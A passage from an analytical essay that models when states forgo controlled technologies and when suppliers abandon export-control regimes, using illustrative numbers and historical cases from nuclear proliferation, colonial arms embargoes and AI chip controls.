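The main methods of control affect different terms. A supplier group raises *C* by making the technology harder to get, while a domestic industry or a new smuggling route lowers it. A treaty offers *B*. Sanctions and military threats raise *pS*.

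In an invented example, *V* is 80, *B* is 10, and *pS* is 20, from a one-in-four chance of a punishment worth 80. *C* starts at 60 and falls by 20% a year as the excluded state learns to make the goods itself. The sum *B* + *pS* + *C* therefore starts at 90 and falls below *V* after about ten months, when restraint is no longer worthwhile. After one year *C* is 48 and the sum is 78. After three years *C* is about 31 and the sum about 61.

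To restore restraint at that point, the controlling states would have to close a gap of 19, which they could do by nearly tripling the benefit, from 10 to 29, or by raising the chance of punishment from 25% to 49%. The gap keeps growing each year and reaches 50 once *C* is close to zero. If a technology keeps getting easier to acquire, a control on it can last only if benefits and threats are eventually enough on their own to keep states from acquiring it.

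Controls last much longer when the excluded state progresses more slowly. If *C* fell by only 5% a year, the state would hold back for about three and a half years instead of ten months. This is why a chokepoint such as ASML's lithography machines is so valuable, and why restrictions on AI models look fragile, since competitors have usually followed within months.

A state that holds back may be punished anyway, which the formula leaves out. If the chance of suffering the same punishment anyway is *q*, the threat contributes only (*p* − *q*)*S*. With *p* at 25% and *q* at 20%, a punishment of 80 adds 4 instead of 20. The initial sum is then 74 and the state goes ahead at once, although the punishment is as severe as before. Iran was in a similar position after 2018, because American sanctions returned while it was still within the nuclear limits.

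Bombing a centrifuge plant raises *C* and makes future punishment more believable, but it may also raise *V* if the targeted government concludes that only a bomb will keep it safe. Destroying equipment therefore may not reduce the risk of a bomb. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Why suppliers stay or leave

Suppliers make a calculation of their own. A supplier stays in a control regime while its lost sales, *L*, are smaller than its gain in security, *G*, plus any penalty for leaving, *F*:

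*L* < *G* + *F*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supplier loses 30 in sales by keeping the controls, gains 25 in security and would face a penalty of 10 for leaving. It stays, because 30 is less than the combined 35. Then another supplier starts selling. The excluded state can now get the goods, so the first supplier's security gain, *G*, falls to 5. Its lost sales may fall too, say to 20, because the rival has taken part of the market. But the security gain and the penalty now total only 15, so the first supplier leaves as well.

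British ministers argued similarly in 1957 that China could get the embargoed goods through Eastern Europe. For France in the 1890s, *G* was probably negative in Ethiopia, because an armed Menelik weakened Italy. The United States has so far kept the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC complying with its controls partly through *F*.

The two inequalities also affect each other. When a supplier drops the controls, *C* falls for the excluded state. When *C* falls because the excluded state has learned to make the goods, each supplier's restraint achieves less and the pressure to sell grows. American encryption rules failed this way in the 1990s.

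A control may make a country more secure while one firm bears most of the loss. Treating the country as a single seller hides this conflict, and Nvidia's lobbying is the obvious example of it. A government that wants a control to last has to resist such firms, compensate them, or write the rules so that some of them gain.

### Where legitimacy enters

Hurd argues that a government that accepts a rule as right comes to define its own interests differently. In the model, this lowers *V*. Sweden may have valued a bomb less once its standing abroad rested partly on campaigning for disarmament. Resentment can raise *V*. If having the forbidden technology marks a state as a member of a superior class, acquiring it also brings status, as it seems to have done for India in 1998.

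Legitimacy can also raise *p*. Enforcement depends on people to notice a suspicious shipment, report it, stop the ship and vote for a penalty, and most of them work for third countries. A customs officer has more reason to inspect a shipment if their government thinks the rule is fair.

Suppose acceptance lowers *V* from 80 to 70 in the earlier example. The state then holds back for about 22 months instead of ten. If cooperation by third countries also raises *p* from 25% to 35%, restraint lasts about 34 months. These gains are useful, but *C* keeps falling, so the state still goes ahead in the end. Legitimacy on this scale adds to benefits and threats but doesn't replace them.

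This treatment leaves out belief in the rule itself. A government that believes in a rule may not recalculate every year whether following it is worthwhile, so restraint could last longer than the formula implies. The powerful also have their own reasons to promote such beliefs. Pretorius and Sauer quote Hurd's later observation that those who govern see legitimacy as a way to lower their costs, while for the governed it means accepting rules that make them do things they don't want to do. Excluded states may therefore suspect that an appeal to fairness is a cheaper way to enforce the rules.

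### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate this many causes. The table covers consent, benefits, unity and substitution, and several of these change together from one case to the next. The cases also aren't independent. The NPT appears in three of them, the United States led or helped to lead nearly all of them, and officials who designed the later controls knew about the earlier ones. The technologies also differ so much that a year of delay for a rifle isn't comparable to a year of delay for an AI model.

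These cases are also famous, usually because somebody resisted. A control that worked quietly is less likely to attract historians or journalists. The comparison also leaves out states that never tried to get the technology, the selection problem that Miller examined in nuclear sanctions. Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistics, like Verdier's, handle this problem better because they include states that never sought a bomb, but they cover only nuclear weapons. There is no comparable study of rifles in Africa or AI chips.

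Motives are hard to establish even for well-documented decisions. Hurd considers several methods, including counting how often states comply, studying the reasons they give, and checking whether others defend an institution under threat, but finds none conclusive. The excuses states give are perhaps the most informative evidence. North Korea counted the days of its notice period when it left the NPT, and Iran's ambassador cited the law of treaties, so both governments thought it worth arguing that they had kept within the rules. They may have believed this argument, or they may have made it to persuade Beijing and Moscow.

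The model has the same weakness. Nobody can measure *V*, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can always choose a value that fits. To test the model, someone would have to estimate its terms before each government decided, and do so for enough governments to include cases in which nothing happened.
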